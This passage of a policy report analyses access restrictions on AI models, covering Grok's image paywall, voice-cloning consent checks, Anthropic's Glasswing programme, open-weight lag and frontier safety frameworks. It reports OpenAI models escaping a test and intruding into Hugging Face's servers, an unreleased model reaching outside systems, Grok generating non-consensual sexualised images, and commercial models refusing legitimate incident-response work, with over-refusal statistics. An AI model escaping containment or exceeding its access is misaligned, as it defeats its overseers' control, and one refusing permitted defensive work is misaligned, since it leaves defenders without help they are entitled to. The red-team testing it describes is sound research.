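The paywall can't explain more than part of the improvement. According to AI Forensics, verified users made 22% of Grok's images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. Suppose those users carried on at the same rate, and a share s of the blocked requests came back through new subscriptions. The fraction of images remaining would be

0.22 + 0.78s.

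If nobody had subscribed to get around the block, Grok would still have posted about 970,000 images in nine days at the January peak rate. That is a 78% fall, but still about three times the number from before Musk's post. If a tenth of the blocked requests had returned through new subscriptions, the total would have been about 1.3 million. These figures are rough because verified users' share may have been different at the peak and interest in the trend may have faded anyway. Conger and colleagues report that the paywall significantly reduced the number of images, but they don't say by how much.

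A paywall mainly affects how many images people make, while a content block affects what the images show. The share of images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half to under 10% within two weeks. X announced its content block on 14 January, but some filters may already have been working by then.

The paywall seems unlikely to have caused this fall too. Removing non-payers would have been enough only if there had been a large gap between the two groups, with 10% of paying users' images showing minimal attire, compared with about 65% of everyone else's. According to the Daily Dot, a researcher at AI Forensics was still seeing the same kinds of prompts and results on the day the paywall began, "just fewer than before".

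### What changed after the content block?

X said it would no longer let anyone, including paying users, ask Grok's X account for images of real people in revealing clothing. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) links this and other measures to the global backlash. After the change, Grok ignored most requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

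The block was much weaker outside public posts. Nine Reuters reporters gave the Grok chatbot clothed photos of themselves and one another, and told it the people shown had not consented. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts in mid-January and 29 of 43 in late January, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused the same or nearly the same requests every time. All three are available without a subscription, so a company doesn't need to charge for image editing to prevent this kind of abuse.

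Some abuse also continued on X itself. Fontana and colleagues used an AI model to flag 2,643 suspicious conversations, and one person reviewed them all and confirmed 1,526 cases. In 57 of those, the user claimed to be the person in the picture. Hundreds of people who had presumably paid for access were therefore still misusing it. The researchers had no comparable data from before the restrictions, so their 3% figure doesn't measure how much the restrictions helped.

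Of the 839 users involved, 170 made more than one such request, and these repeat users accounted for 56.2% of cases. The nine most active accounted for 20.3%, or about 34 cases each in just over five weeks, even though the researchers saw only a sample of Grok's conversations. Payment records should make repeat users the easiest to identify and ban. Yet they made up a substantial share of cases throughout the study, which suggests that X made little use of those records or was slow to act on them.

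### How did regulators and xAI respond?

Regulators did not treat the paywall as a solution. Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January, three days after the paywall made headlines. It called the later content block "a welcome development" but kept the case open (Ofcom, 2026). Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok altogether, and the European Commission opened a formal investigation of X on 26 January.

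Both investigations were unresolved in autumn 2026. Ofcom has narrowed its case to X's duties on illegal content, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). The regulator can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok. An EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect in early December, but Vergnolle questions whether new rules will help if regulators don't enforce the existing ones.

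In March, xAI ended much of the remaining free access to Grok Imagine, its image and video tool. Users found that they now needed a subscription, and some subscribers reported cuts of up to 80% in how much they could generate, according to CTech's *New Grok Imagine limits spark user fury*. xAI gave no official explanation at the time, and users disagreed about whether it was responding to abuse and lawsuits or trying to sell subscriptions. LatestLY's *xAI Restricts Grok Imagine Image and Video Generation to SuperGrok Subscribers* (2026) attributes the change to growth in the number of users. A shortage of computing capacity would also explain the cuts for existing subscribers.

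### Microsoft reviews the use as well as the customer

A company that limits a feature to business customers can also review how they plan to use it, as Microsoft does under its Limited Access policy. In 2022 Microsoft began requiring customers to apply before using facial recognition on its Azure cloud. Applicants must state their intended use, and approval covers only uses that Microsoft permits. A longtime paying customer can therefore be refused if it wants to identify people in a way the policy doesn't allow.

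The policy also covers custom synthetic voices, which Azure builds from recordings of a real person. The customer must apply and provide a recording of that person agreeing to the use of their voice. Microsoft compares the voice in this statement with the voice in the other recordings.

Microsoft's method checks for consent, which neither a payment nor an ordinary contract does. The person most at risk from a cloned voice or an edited photo is usually not the customer, and knowing who the customer is doesn't show that this other person has agreed. A fraudster might fake the consent statement with another cloning tool, and Microsoft still depends partly on customers to describe their plans honestly, but the method makes them produce evidence of consent rather than just claim to have it.

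### Cloning a voice by ticking a box

Many voice-cloning products require much less. Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, assessed six of them in March 2025. Four, from ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, had no meaningful technical check that the speaker had agreed to the cloning. Users only had to tick a box confirming that they had the right to clone the voice.

The other two companies, Descript and Resemble AI, did more to make misuse difficult. Descript, for example, asked for a recording of a consent statement. This is harder to get around than a checkbox, because a clip from someone's social media page is unlikely to contain that statement.

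The test examined safeguards, not how often people used the products for fraud, so it can't show how much harm a better check prevents. Still, a ticked box can't stop anyone willing to lie. A monthly fee would do little about the most serious cases, because a scammer who hopes to take thousands of dollars from a victim's family can easily afford it.

### When the safety measure is also for sale

A company that charges for a risky feature has a reason to keep offering it. On 6 January, while sexualised images were spreading, X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history, though he didn't mention the images. Two days later, Grok's refusals began to include a link to subscribe. 404 Media's *Masterful Gambit* described the paywall as an attempt to make money from the abuse.

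A restriction that earns a company money can still reduce harm. Fees can pay for reviewers and monitoring, and the company may also have good safety reasons for the rule. Its behaviour after introducing the rule is better evidence of how seriously it takes safety than the reasons it gives. A company that is serious about safety would close free routes to the feature at the same time, ban paying customers who break the rules, and turn away buyers who fail its checks.

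Limiting a feature to paying or business customers is most useful against casual or bulk misuse when the feature also has many legitimate uses. It works better if the company acts on its payment records, and a contract helps most when the customer has assets to lose and can supervise its staff. No group of customers has a legitimate need to sexualise a stranger's photo without consent, so the company should block that for everyone, including those who pay.

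## Who gains from restricted access, and who loses?

Access restrictions also affect people who never misuse the models. The clearest winners so far are the large software makers that Anthropic invited to join Project Glasswing. Defenders whose legitimate requests the models refuse have lost out, as have independent researchers and entire countries. How long the winners keep their advantage depends on how quickly open-weight models catch up.

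### Early access at 13 large organisations

Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, used Glasswing's launch to measure how access to a restricted model affects defenders. He counted publicly disclosed flaws in the software of 13 organisations with early access to the Mythos Preview model. They include Microsoft, Google, Apple, the Linux Foundation and Anthropic itself, and all are headquartered in the United States.

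To separate Mythos Preview's effect from a general rise in flaw-finding, Mosk used a comparison group of 267 Chinese firms, from Huawei and Lenovo to small makers of home routers. None could have joined Glasswing, because Anthropic had barred companies with majority Chinese ownership from all its models since September 2025. Many also make products similar to those of Glasswing members, such as phones, operating systems and network equipment. Other large Western companies were a poor choice because some might have been among the roughly 150 unnamed organisations Anthropic added to Glasswing in June. The Chinese firms could still use Chinese AI models, so the comparison measures what Mythos Preview added to other AI tools, not the effect of using AI at all.

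Mosk compared the six months before the launch with the six months after it. If N is the number of flaws a firm disclosed in a month, then

effect = change in log(1 + N) at Glasswing firms − change in log(1 + N) at Chinese firms.

The logarithm puts large and small firms on the same proportional scale. The effect was 0.784, which means the Glasswing firms' disclosures more than doubled relative to the Chinese firms' (e^0.784 is about 2.2). That is about 36 extra flaws a month for each firm, on top of an earlier average of 29. When Mosk reran the analysis as if the launch had happened a year earlier, he found no effect.

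High-impact flaws rose about two and a half times, so the extra flaws were not trivial. AI finds memory errors most easily because a crash confirms them, but flaws that can't be found without understanding what the software should do rose about as much.

The firms also fixed flaws as quickly as before. Mosk used records from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' reports to software makers and notes when a fix is released. The data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%, but they cover only flaws that the makers have fixed and disclosed. Anthropic said its partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws within a month, most of them still undisclosed at the time. Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month across all 13 organisations, so a backlog of unfixed flaws may have built up that his data don't cover.

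*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) predicts this kind of bottleneck, especially in open-source projects. AI can produce reports quickly, but maintainers still have to check each one and release a fix. Mosk's raw counts fit that prediction. Google's disclosures rose from 70 a month before the launch to 671 between June and September, while the Linux Foundation's rose from 8.9 to 9.5. The two organisations differ in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence that a flaw-finding model helps most where there are already plenty of engineers to handle its findings.

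### How much of the rise came from the model?

The most direct evidence is who found the flaws. Before getting access, the average Glasswing firm published about 4 flaws a month that its own staff had found; afterwards, it published 32. But these internal finds explain only about a third of the total rise. Reports from outsiders, who had no access to Mythos Preview, roughly tripled. Better public AI tools may explain some of that growth. Companies often don't credit their own staff, though, so the true internal share is probably higher.

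Mosk also compared the Glasswing firms with 26 large companies outside China, such as Oracle and Intel. This comparison runs only to the end of May, before any of those companies could have joined through the expansion. The effect was 0.339, a rise of about 40%, which is much smaller than the main result but covers only the first two months of access. In the comparison with Chinese firms, the effects in those two months were 0.24 and 0.52, which average to nearly the same figure. Only that comparison covers later months.

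### Did attackers exploit fewer flaws?

Publishing a flaw also tells attackers about it, and many users are slow to install fixes. Doubling disclosures could therefore have increased attacks, but Mosk found no evidence that it did. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication. That share then fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms' share.

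The share fell mostly because the firms published more flaws, not because attackers exploited fewer. Suppose attackers exploit 7 of 500 published flaws, or 1.4%. If the firms then publish 1,100 and attackers still exploit 7, the share falls to about 0.6% even though no attacks were prevented. In Mosk's counts, the firms published about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months, both before and after the launch. These counts rule out a doubling of attacks, but they are too small to rule out a moderate change in either direction.

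The fall in the share is uncertain, and Mosk calls it suggestive. It is smaller when measured over three months instead of one, and no longer statistically significant compared with the Chinese firms. Evidence of attacks on Chinese products also takes much longer to appear, a median of 175 days after publication, so the comparison group contained only eight flaws with known exploitation within three months.

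If the model let defenders find flaws before attackers did, there should eventually be fewer zero-days, which are flaws that attackers are already using when the public learns of them. Their number had not fallen by September, but attackers had probably developed most of that summer's exploits before Glasswing began.

### What would open release have done?

Mosk's study has three important limits. First, Anthropic chose participants with unusual resources, which might have pulled ahead without the model, although their disclosures had not begun to diverge before they got it. Second, Chinese firms follow different rules. They must report flaws to a government ministry within two days, and researchers may not publish details before a fix exists. Mosk found no sign that China tightened these rules after the launch, but public data would not include any flaws the state kept secret. Third, he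 could see when a software maker released a fix but not whether anyone installed it.

Even without these limits, the study would show the benefit of having access, not the benefit of denying it to others. The Chinese firms lacked the model, but so did most attackers. Open release might have helped those firms and thousands of smaller companies find more of their own flaws, but it would also have given criminals the same tool. The study included no group under open release.

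The result still counters one objection to restricting access, that defenders would do little with a head start, because at least some of them used it. Whether keeping everyone else out was worth it depends on who else would have gained from access.

### Whom does a restriction delay?

In Commey's model, a group that finds substitutes at a rate of λ a year waits 1/λ years on average. Illustrative rates of 0.95 for well-funded adversaries and 0.70 for ordinary defenders give average waits of 1.05 and 1.43 years, respectively.

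To compare the groups over a long period, he adds up the time each can expect to spend with a substitute, giving less weight to later years. With a discount rate ρ, the total is

A = λ ÷ (ρ × (λ + ρ)).

Commey sets ρ at 0.35. Adversaries then get 0.95 ÷ (0.35 × 1.30), or about 2.09 discounted years of access, and defenders get 0.70 ÷ (0.35 × 1.05), or about 1.90, so the restriction gives adversaries an advantage of roughly two months. Access time, A, always rises with the rate of finding substitutes, λ, so a restriction favours adversaries in access time exactly when they find substitutes faster than defenders do. This is true only on average, and at these rates defenders would still find a substitute first about 42% of the time.

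Leakage matters here as well. Every relay or stolen account that serves attackers raises their λ, while honest defenders mostly don't use such routes.

The argument so far, which seems to favour open release, leaves out unskilled attackers, who have few ways to find a substitute. The table uses Commey's rates to show each group's chance of still lacking a substitute, and therefore of gaining from open release.

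| Time since the restriction began | Well-funded adversaries | Ordinary defenders | Unskilled attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 62% | 70% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 year | 39% | 50% | Nearly 100% |
| 2 years | 15% | 25% | Nearly 100% |

Suppose the model is equally useful to defenders, skilled adversaries and unskilled attackers, and that it does as much good in defenders' hands as harm in skilled adversaries' hands. After a year, open release adds 0.50 units of benefit and 0.39 units of harm, a net gain of 0.11. But it also gives unskilled attackers almost a full unit of capability. If they do even 11% as much harm with it as skilled adversaries would, the net gain disappears.

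That is a low bar, given how much a coding agent could do without a skilled operator in Sperisen and colleagues' test.

If a hostile state already has an equivalent model, restricting access does not slow that state but still takes a tool away from defenders. Commey concludes that the restriction is then justified only if the other misuse it prevents outweighs what the defenders lose.

His full model compares four policies: keeping access controlled, giving selected defenders a head start before public release, releasing open weights with safeguards, and releasing them with almost none. With his baseline values, the head start does best. He then tried 2,048 combinations of values, and controlled access did best in 18.3% of them. That share was 2.5% among the combinations with the least opportunistic misuse and 38.2% among those with the most.

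These percentages depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose, so they are not probabilities. Controlled access came out ahead 7.7% of the time when he narrowed the ranges and 32.3% when he widened them. His model also treats all hosted access as a single policy, so it can help a company think about whether to publish an AI model's weights, but it doesn't show whether a penetration tester should get more help than a member of the public.

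### Responders locked out during an attack

Defenders can lose access when they most need it. In July 2026 the AI repository Hugging Face found an intruder in its systems. The intruder turned out to be the OpenAI models that had escaped a test. They had moved through several groups of servers over a weekend, leaving a log of more than 17,000 events.

The security team wanted AI agents to reconstruct the attack from this log. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team first tried leading commercial models, whose safeguards blocked the requests for containing real attack commands and exploit code. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own servers and finished in hours a job that would usually take days.

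Hugging Face didn't name the models that refused. A later account, *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) stressed that the company had tried American models before turning to a Chinese one.

Siddik (2026) points out in *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* that an incident responder may need to submit the same code and attack records as an attacker. A verified-access programme should solve this kind of dual-use problem, because the company would already know who the responder is.

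But approval takes time, and even Anthropic's two-day target for Defense Access is slow for a team with an intruder on its network. Defenders would need approval before an incident, and organisations without a security team are the least likely to have it. Commey suggests an emergency mode for responders the provider has already identified. Access would be limited to one case, take place in isolated workspaces and be reviewed later.

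One incident can't show how often safeguards block defensive work, and Hugging Face did not report how many requests failed or whether it asked for an exemption. It said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and advised having a capable model vetted and ready to run in-house.

### How common are wrongful refusals?

The problem extends well beyond Hugging Face. Models also refused many requests for legitimate defensive work in Campbell and colleagues' competition data and in Saebo and colleagues' newer test.

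Refusals add up over a long investigation. If a model refuses a share r of requests independently, the chance of completing n requests without a refusal is

(1 − r)^n.

If each request had an 11.6% chance of being refused, the rate Campbell and colleagues reported for requests that didn't mention authorisation, a defender would get through 20 requests without a refusal less than 9% of the time. In practice, refusals tend to cluster around certain material, so some investigations would go smoothly and others would stop almost at once. A person can rephrase or skip a refused question, but an automated agent working through thousands of log entries may leave gaps that nobody notices.

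These tests measure how often models refuse, but not how much harm the refusals cause. A refusal may delay a defender by two minutes, or it may cause them to miss the command that reveals where the attacker went next. Nobody has published the figures needed to estimate that harm: how often safeguards block real defensive work, how long it takes to get an exemption, and what happens in the meantime.

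### Independent researchers

More than 7,000 outside people and teams received credit for finding software flaws in 2024. Many earn money from bug bounties, which companies pay for valid reports. None of them got Mythos Preview, so when Glasswing began, those who searched the participants' software had to compete with in-house teams that had it.

Mosk followed 7,237 of these researchers. Those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' software moved to other targets. They reported 57% fewer flaws in that software than researchers who had never worked on it. They also reported about two and a half times as many in the software of other companies outside China, and were just as likely as before to report something in a given month.

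Companies outside Glasswing benefited unexpectedly, because more people were now looking for flaws in their software. The effect on each researcher was small, though. Even those who had done most of their work on Glasswing software reported only about one fewer flaw there every two years. Some of the shift may have begun before the launch. Mosk didn't measure income, so researchers who kept finding flaws may still have earned less.

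Individuals can now apply for access to Mythos too, but not for help with exploit development. That limit may matter more as AI spreads. Pesoli and colleagues expect suspected flaws to become easy to find and plentiful, while reports with strong evidence become more valuable. A working demonstration is often the best evidence that a flaw matters. A testing firm with Red Team Access can ask the model for one, but an independent researcher has to build it alone or use a less restricted model.

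### Countries without access

Anthropic doesn't serve China or Russia, and Mosk compares the effect to an export control set by a private company. One argument for the exclusion is that Anthropic has linked Chinese state operators to an espionage campaign run through Claude. Another is that a Chinese company that found flaws using Mythos would have to report them to its government within two days.

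Still, unfixed flaws in one country's products can harm people elsewhere. Chinese firms make routers and cameras, and attackers take over large numbers of such devices to use together in further attacks. If Chinese manufacturers find fewer of the flaws in their products, the victims may include people in countries that Anthropic does serve.

Friendly countries can lose access too. In June 2026, businesses and governments in allied states lost access to two Anthropic models without warning after a US government order, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). The paper argues that a country which relies on foreign AI for its cyber defence depends on access that another government can withdraw within days.

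Most countries cannot build a national alternative. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the cost of the most advanced models grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year, and two countries control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run them. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend negotiating guarantees of access, running models on domestic computers and keeping open-weight models in reserve.

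Most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings, such as unpatched systems and default passwords. A country without access to the best models can fix those problems with tools it already has, so losing access is more a future risk than a present emergency. The risk will grow if attackers get better AI and excluded defenders don't.

### What do identity checks do to privacy?

Users who get access may have to give up some privacy. An applicant to Anthropic's cyber programme may hand over a passport and a live image of their face. If a thief copies these, the applicant can't replace them as easily as a password. Companies may also use outside firms for such checks, which gives attackers another target. Anthropic's trouble with Mythos Preview began in a vendor's systems, and identity records could leak in a similar way.

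Wybitul's warning about linking real identities to requests applies especially to security researchers, who may ask about flaws that nobody has fixed. Commey lists surveillance, exposed prompts and discriminatory refusals among the downsides of controlled access, but his model combines them with other effects in a single number, so it can't measure how large they are.

Some security researchers work and receive public credit under online names. An identity check would require them to trust the AI company and anyone who can compel it to hand over records, even though it wouldn't reveal their identities to the public. People who investigate powerful companies or live under hostile governments have good reason to hesitate, and they may be among the defenders a programme's operators would most like to help.

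Routine identity checks may also help scammers, because people become less suspicious of requests for a passport and a selfie as more services make them. The criminal who led victims through a genuine identity check on lookalike websites relied on people finding such requests normal.

Companies can reduce these risks by deleting identity documents after a check and storing identities separately from prompts. They can't eliminate the risks, because they need some link between a person and an account to investigate misuse. A defender who runs an open-weight model in-house avoids the problem. At Hugging Face, for example, the attack data and the stolen credentials in it never left the company's servers.

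### How far behind are open-weight models?

Restricting access to a capability loses much of its value once an open-weight model can do the same work, because attackers can use that model too.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this delay by finding the earlier closed model that performs about as well as each new open-weight one. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated the delay at four to seven months. Barry reached a similar figure for the research group Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, using a combined index of cyber tests. The newest result is from December 2026, in AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*.

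| Source | Open-weight model | What it matched | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests | Models released January to September 2025 | Earlier closed models | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, 70 short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Barry, combined index | GLM-5.3 | The best closed models of the time | 6 to 7 months |
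| AISI, three new simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mythos 5 | About 5 months, counting to the release of the weights |

The last row matters most for gates. In June, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of defenders. By November, anyone could download a model that performed about as well on these networks. The gate therefore no longer protects the capability it did in June, though it still protects some, since neither model completed AISI's hardest network and Anthropic has since released stronger ones.

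The delay also depends on the task. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, well below the newest closed models. Woodward and Rogoyski note that on a test of 41 browser flaws, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the program, while the best closed models did so about 20 times. It did better on attacks with many steps. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that it solved tasks from a set that no publicly evaluated model could solve at the end of 2025.

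Price is unlikely to keep attackers away. AISI estimated that one long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, although V4-Pro made less progress. Hardware is a bigger obstacle. Kimi K3's developer recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run it, so most people would have to rent access from a hosting service.

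This weakens the best argument for gates in Commey's model, which assumes that unskilled attackers have almost no substitutes. That may be true in the first months after a new capability appears. But once a cheap hosting service offers an equivalent model without safeguards, unskilled attackers can get around the gate too.

What a gate can buy is time, so its value depends on how quickly defenders use that time. If selected defenders put their protections in place at a rate of μ a year, and their head start has no fixed end, the chance that they finish before adversaries find a substitute is

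μ ÷ (μ + λ).

Commey sets μ at 2.5, which means defenders take nearly five months on average. With his λ of 0.95, they finish first 72% of the time. If adversaries waited only six months on average, in line with the open-weight delay, λ would be 2 and defenders would finish first 56% of the time. With that same six-month wait, defenders who need a year on average would finish first 33% of the time.

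These figures are rough, because the delay between two models' releases is not the same as the time a particular attacker needs to put the second one to use. But they suggest that restricting access helps a company like Google, which can find and fix flaws within weeks, far more than a hospital that takes a year to install the fixes.

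## How do safety frameworks and governments rely on gates?

Gates also affect whether a company releases a dangerous model. If it can filter out the riskiest capabilities for everyone except vetted users, it may approve a release it would otherwise delay or cancel. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make this decision under a frontier safety framework, a written policy that links dangerous capability levels to required safeguards. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first such policy appeared that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later listed twelve companies that had published one.

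### From a dangerous capability to a release decision

The company first decides which capabilities would be dangerous. It might set one threshold at the ability to help a novice make a known biological weapon. It then tests each new model, and must apply safeguards if the model crosses a threshold or if the company can't rule out that it has. Finally, the company judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Tests can inform this judgement, but they can't settle how much risk is too much, and the company also wants to sell the model.

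OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* concerns severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each main type of danger. A model that reaches High must have adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical must also have them during development.

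Astra went through this process in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. On 18 August it said it had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) while it strengthened its safeguards. An unreleased model had accessed outside systems during an internal test. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI was also preparing a new version of its framework, whose published text dated from April 2025.

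OpenAI released Astra, its first model at the Critical level, on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), this level means that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

OpenAI's plan for releasing such a model included restricted access. A group of testers would be able to use it for advanced cyber work first, and OpenAI would then extend that access through Daybreak Blue. Other users would get Astra with filters. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that these safeguards could interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

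### Does a gate count as a safeguard?

All three companies treat restricted access as a way to reduce risk, but they differ in what they ask of it.

OpenAI's framework gives gates the clearest role. For each plausible route to severe harm, OpenAI has to support at least one of three claims: malicious users can't get the dangerous help out of the model, even with jailbreaks; monitoring will catch them before they do too much damage; or the people who have access won't use it to cause severe harm. OpenAI calls the last of these trust-based access.

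A gate can therefore be the main safeguard against a particular danger. OpenAI staff set out the evidence in an internal safeguards report, an internal advisory group reviews it, and the company's leaders decide. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets no maximum error rate for vetting or maximum rate of leakage. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises the safeguards sections more generally for not stating how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work, which means the framework commits the company to little.

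Anthropic's older rules were stricter on this point. The original policy set out capability levels and the protections each one required, and Anthropic committed to pause if it couldn't put those protections in place in time. Under version 2.2, from 2025, Anthropic could give trusted users a model with reduced safeguards only if it showed that other controls, such as vetting, monitoring and secure access, provided equivalent assurance.

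Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes. The new version relies less on binding commitments and more on risk reports, in which Anthropic explains how its models' capabilities, the threats and the protections relate to one another, and estimates the overall risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version in effect since 8 July, also has rules for outside reviewers of these reports. A risk report can cover the verified-access programmes, and a good reviewer would ask about them, but this protects less than an explicit test of equivalence would.

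Companies can also change their own thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes updated thresholds for AI that automates AI research and for help with new biological and chemical weapons. Companies can have good reasons for such changes as they learn more about the dangers, but the changes make it harder for outsiders to tell whether a model is safer or the company has changed its standard.

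When a model reaches what Google calls a critical capability level, Google prepares a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards are good enough, and an internal body has to approve it. Version 3.0 of Google's safety framework, from September 2025, listed user verification as a possible safeguard, alongside measures such as monitoring and jailbreak detection. Version 3.1, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), followed in April. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the update, welcomes its higher security standard, which covers threats from insiders and well-resourced criminal groups, but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited accountability to outsiders.

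| Framework | Role of a gate | Evidence the company must produce | Separate case for admitted users |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | One of three accepted arguments against misuse | Internal safeguards report | Yes, if OpenAI relies on trust-based access |
| Anthropic, version 2.2, until February 2026 | Replaces some default safeguards | Proof of equivalent assurance | Yes |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | Part of the overall assessment of risk | Risk reports, sometimes with outside review | Left to the risk report |
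| Google, since September 2025 | One possible safeguard | Safety case approved internally | Part of the same safety case |

### One model, two versions

Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, use the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable is available to everyone because it has strong cyber and biology safeguards. Users can apply for access to Mythos through the cyber programme or a similar one for the life sciences.

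For most work, the difference between Fable and Mythos is tiny. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3% on a set of scientific research tasks. The versions differ mainly in cybersecurity and biology, where Fable's filters apply.

The restricted capabilities also spread quickly to other models. By November, Opus 5.5, which Anthropic recommends for everyday work, outperformed September's Mythos 5.1 on two cyber tests and a protein design test when Anthropic ran it without safeguards. Anthropic's filters on an everyday model therefore have to prevent misuse of abilities that the company was reserving for vetted users about two months earlier.

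System cards, the safety reports that companies publish with their models, contain some evidence about both versions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 defines two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and the higher one, CB-2, if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the 5.1 model had reached only CB-1.

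It reached the same conclusion on CB-2 for the 5.2 model. Anthropic had given people with relevant expertise 16 hours to work on research problems with Mythos 5.2. One set of problems involved bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Of the 16 people who worked on these, 13 said they couldn't have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' reports without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged which ideas were new or important.

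Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees that the model falls short of CB-2 but complains that it is unclear what result would have crossed the threshold. This matters for the life sciences gate because the main danger at CB-1 comes from people with little training, whom a professional check should mostly exclude. As models approach CB-2, more of the danger comes from competent scientists who lack one rare skill, many of whom could pass the check.

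According to the 5.1 card, Mythos 5.1 cooperated with misuse and accepted claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. Users who pass the check face fewer filters, so Anthropic has to rely more on choosing the right people and monitoring what they do.

Even so, the card's evidence is mostly about the model and its filters. The cyber chapter has sections on capabilities, on what the safeguards cover and on attempts to break them, including by outsiders. It has no section on how many bad applicants pass the vetting, how many approved accounts are used by people who were not approved, or how many approvals Anthropic has withdrawn.

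Monitoring also has a gap, because eligible customers can use Fable 5.2 with no data retention until Anthropic's automated monitoring for them is available. Anthropic normally keeps data from Fable users for 30 days.

### Testing what an approved user would get

A test of the public version can miss problems that appear only when a company lifts some safeguards. SecureBio found such a problem in GPT-6.2 Astra before OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

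For its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio asked several versions of the same model for help evading biosecurity screening. One had all the protections the public would get. Another had no biology classifiers but kept the refusals OpenAI had trained into it. A third had neither the classifiers nor the trained refusals.

The fully protected version always refused. With the classifiers off, an early version of the model rarely refused, unlike the older GPT-6 Astra. SecureBio sent OpenAI its preliminary findings on 30 October and received updated versions a week later. The corrected model refused every request on that test, even without the classifiers.

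The public would not have noticed the original weakness because the classifiers masked it, but a vetted scientist whose approval removed those classifiers might have. SecureBio didn't test OpenAI's biology access programme, so its report doesn't show that any approved user could have got this help. But the case illustrates why a framework should require tests of every version a company offers, and why an outside evaluator needs access to the less protected ones.

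### Can a gate excuse an unsafe release?

The main worry about using gates in this way is that a company can release a model it couldn't safely give to everyone, without knowing how many of the wrong people get it. Suppose a company has A approved accounts, a share ℓ of them leak, and k outsiders use each leaked account. If J more people get past the filters on the public version, the number of outsiders with the restricted capability is

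A × ℓ × k + J.

Companies put considerable effort into estimating how hard it is to get past the filters, which determines J. They pay people to attack the filters, and they publish some of the results. They publish almost nothing about the leakage rate, ℓ. If a company has 10,000 approved accounts and a dozen people use each leaked one, as in the relay that Anthropic found, a leakage rate of 0.01% would give 12 outsiders access, and a rate of 1% would give it to 1,200. A company that doesn't know which rate is closer to the truth can't estimate the remaining risk well.

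It could find out by investigating a random sample of accounts. If it examines n of them, finds no leaks and has a chance p of recognising a leaked account, it can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below

3 ÷ (n × p).

To show that fewer than one account in 1,000 leaks, the company would have to examine 3,000 accounts if it could detect every leak, or 6,000 if it could detect only half of them. That is a lot of work, but reasonable for a company that wants to rely on the gate. For a small tier, it could examine every account.

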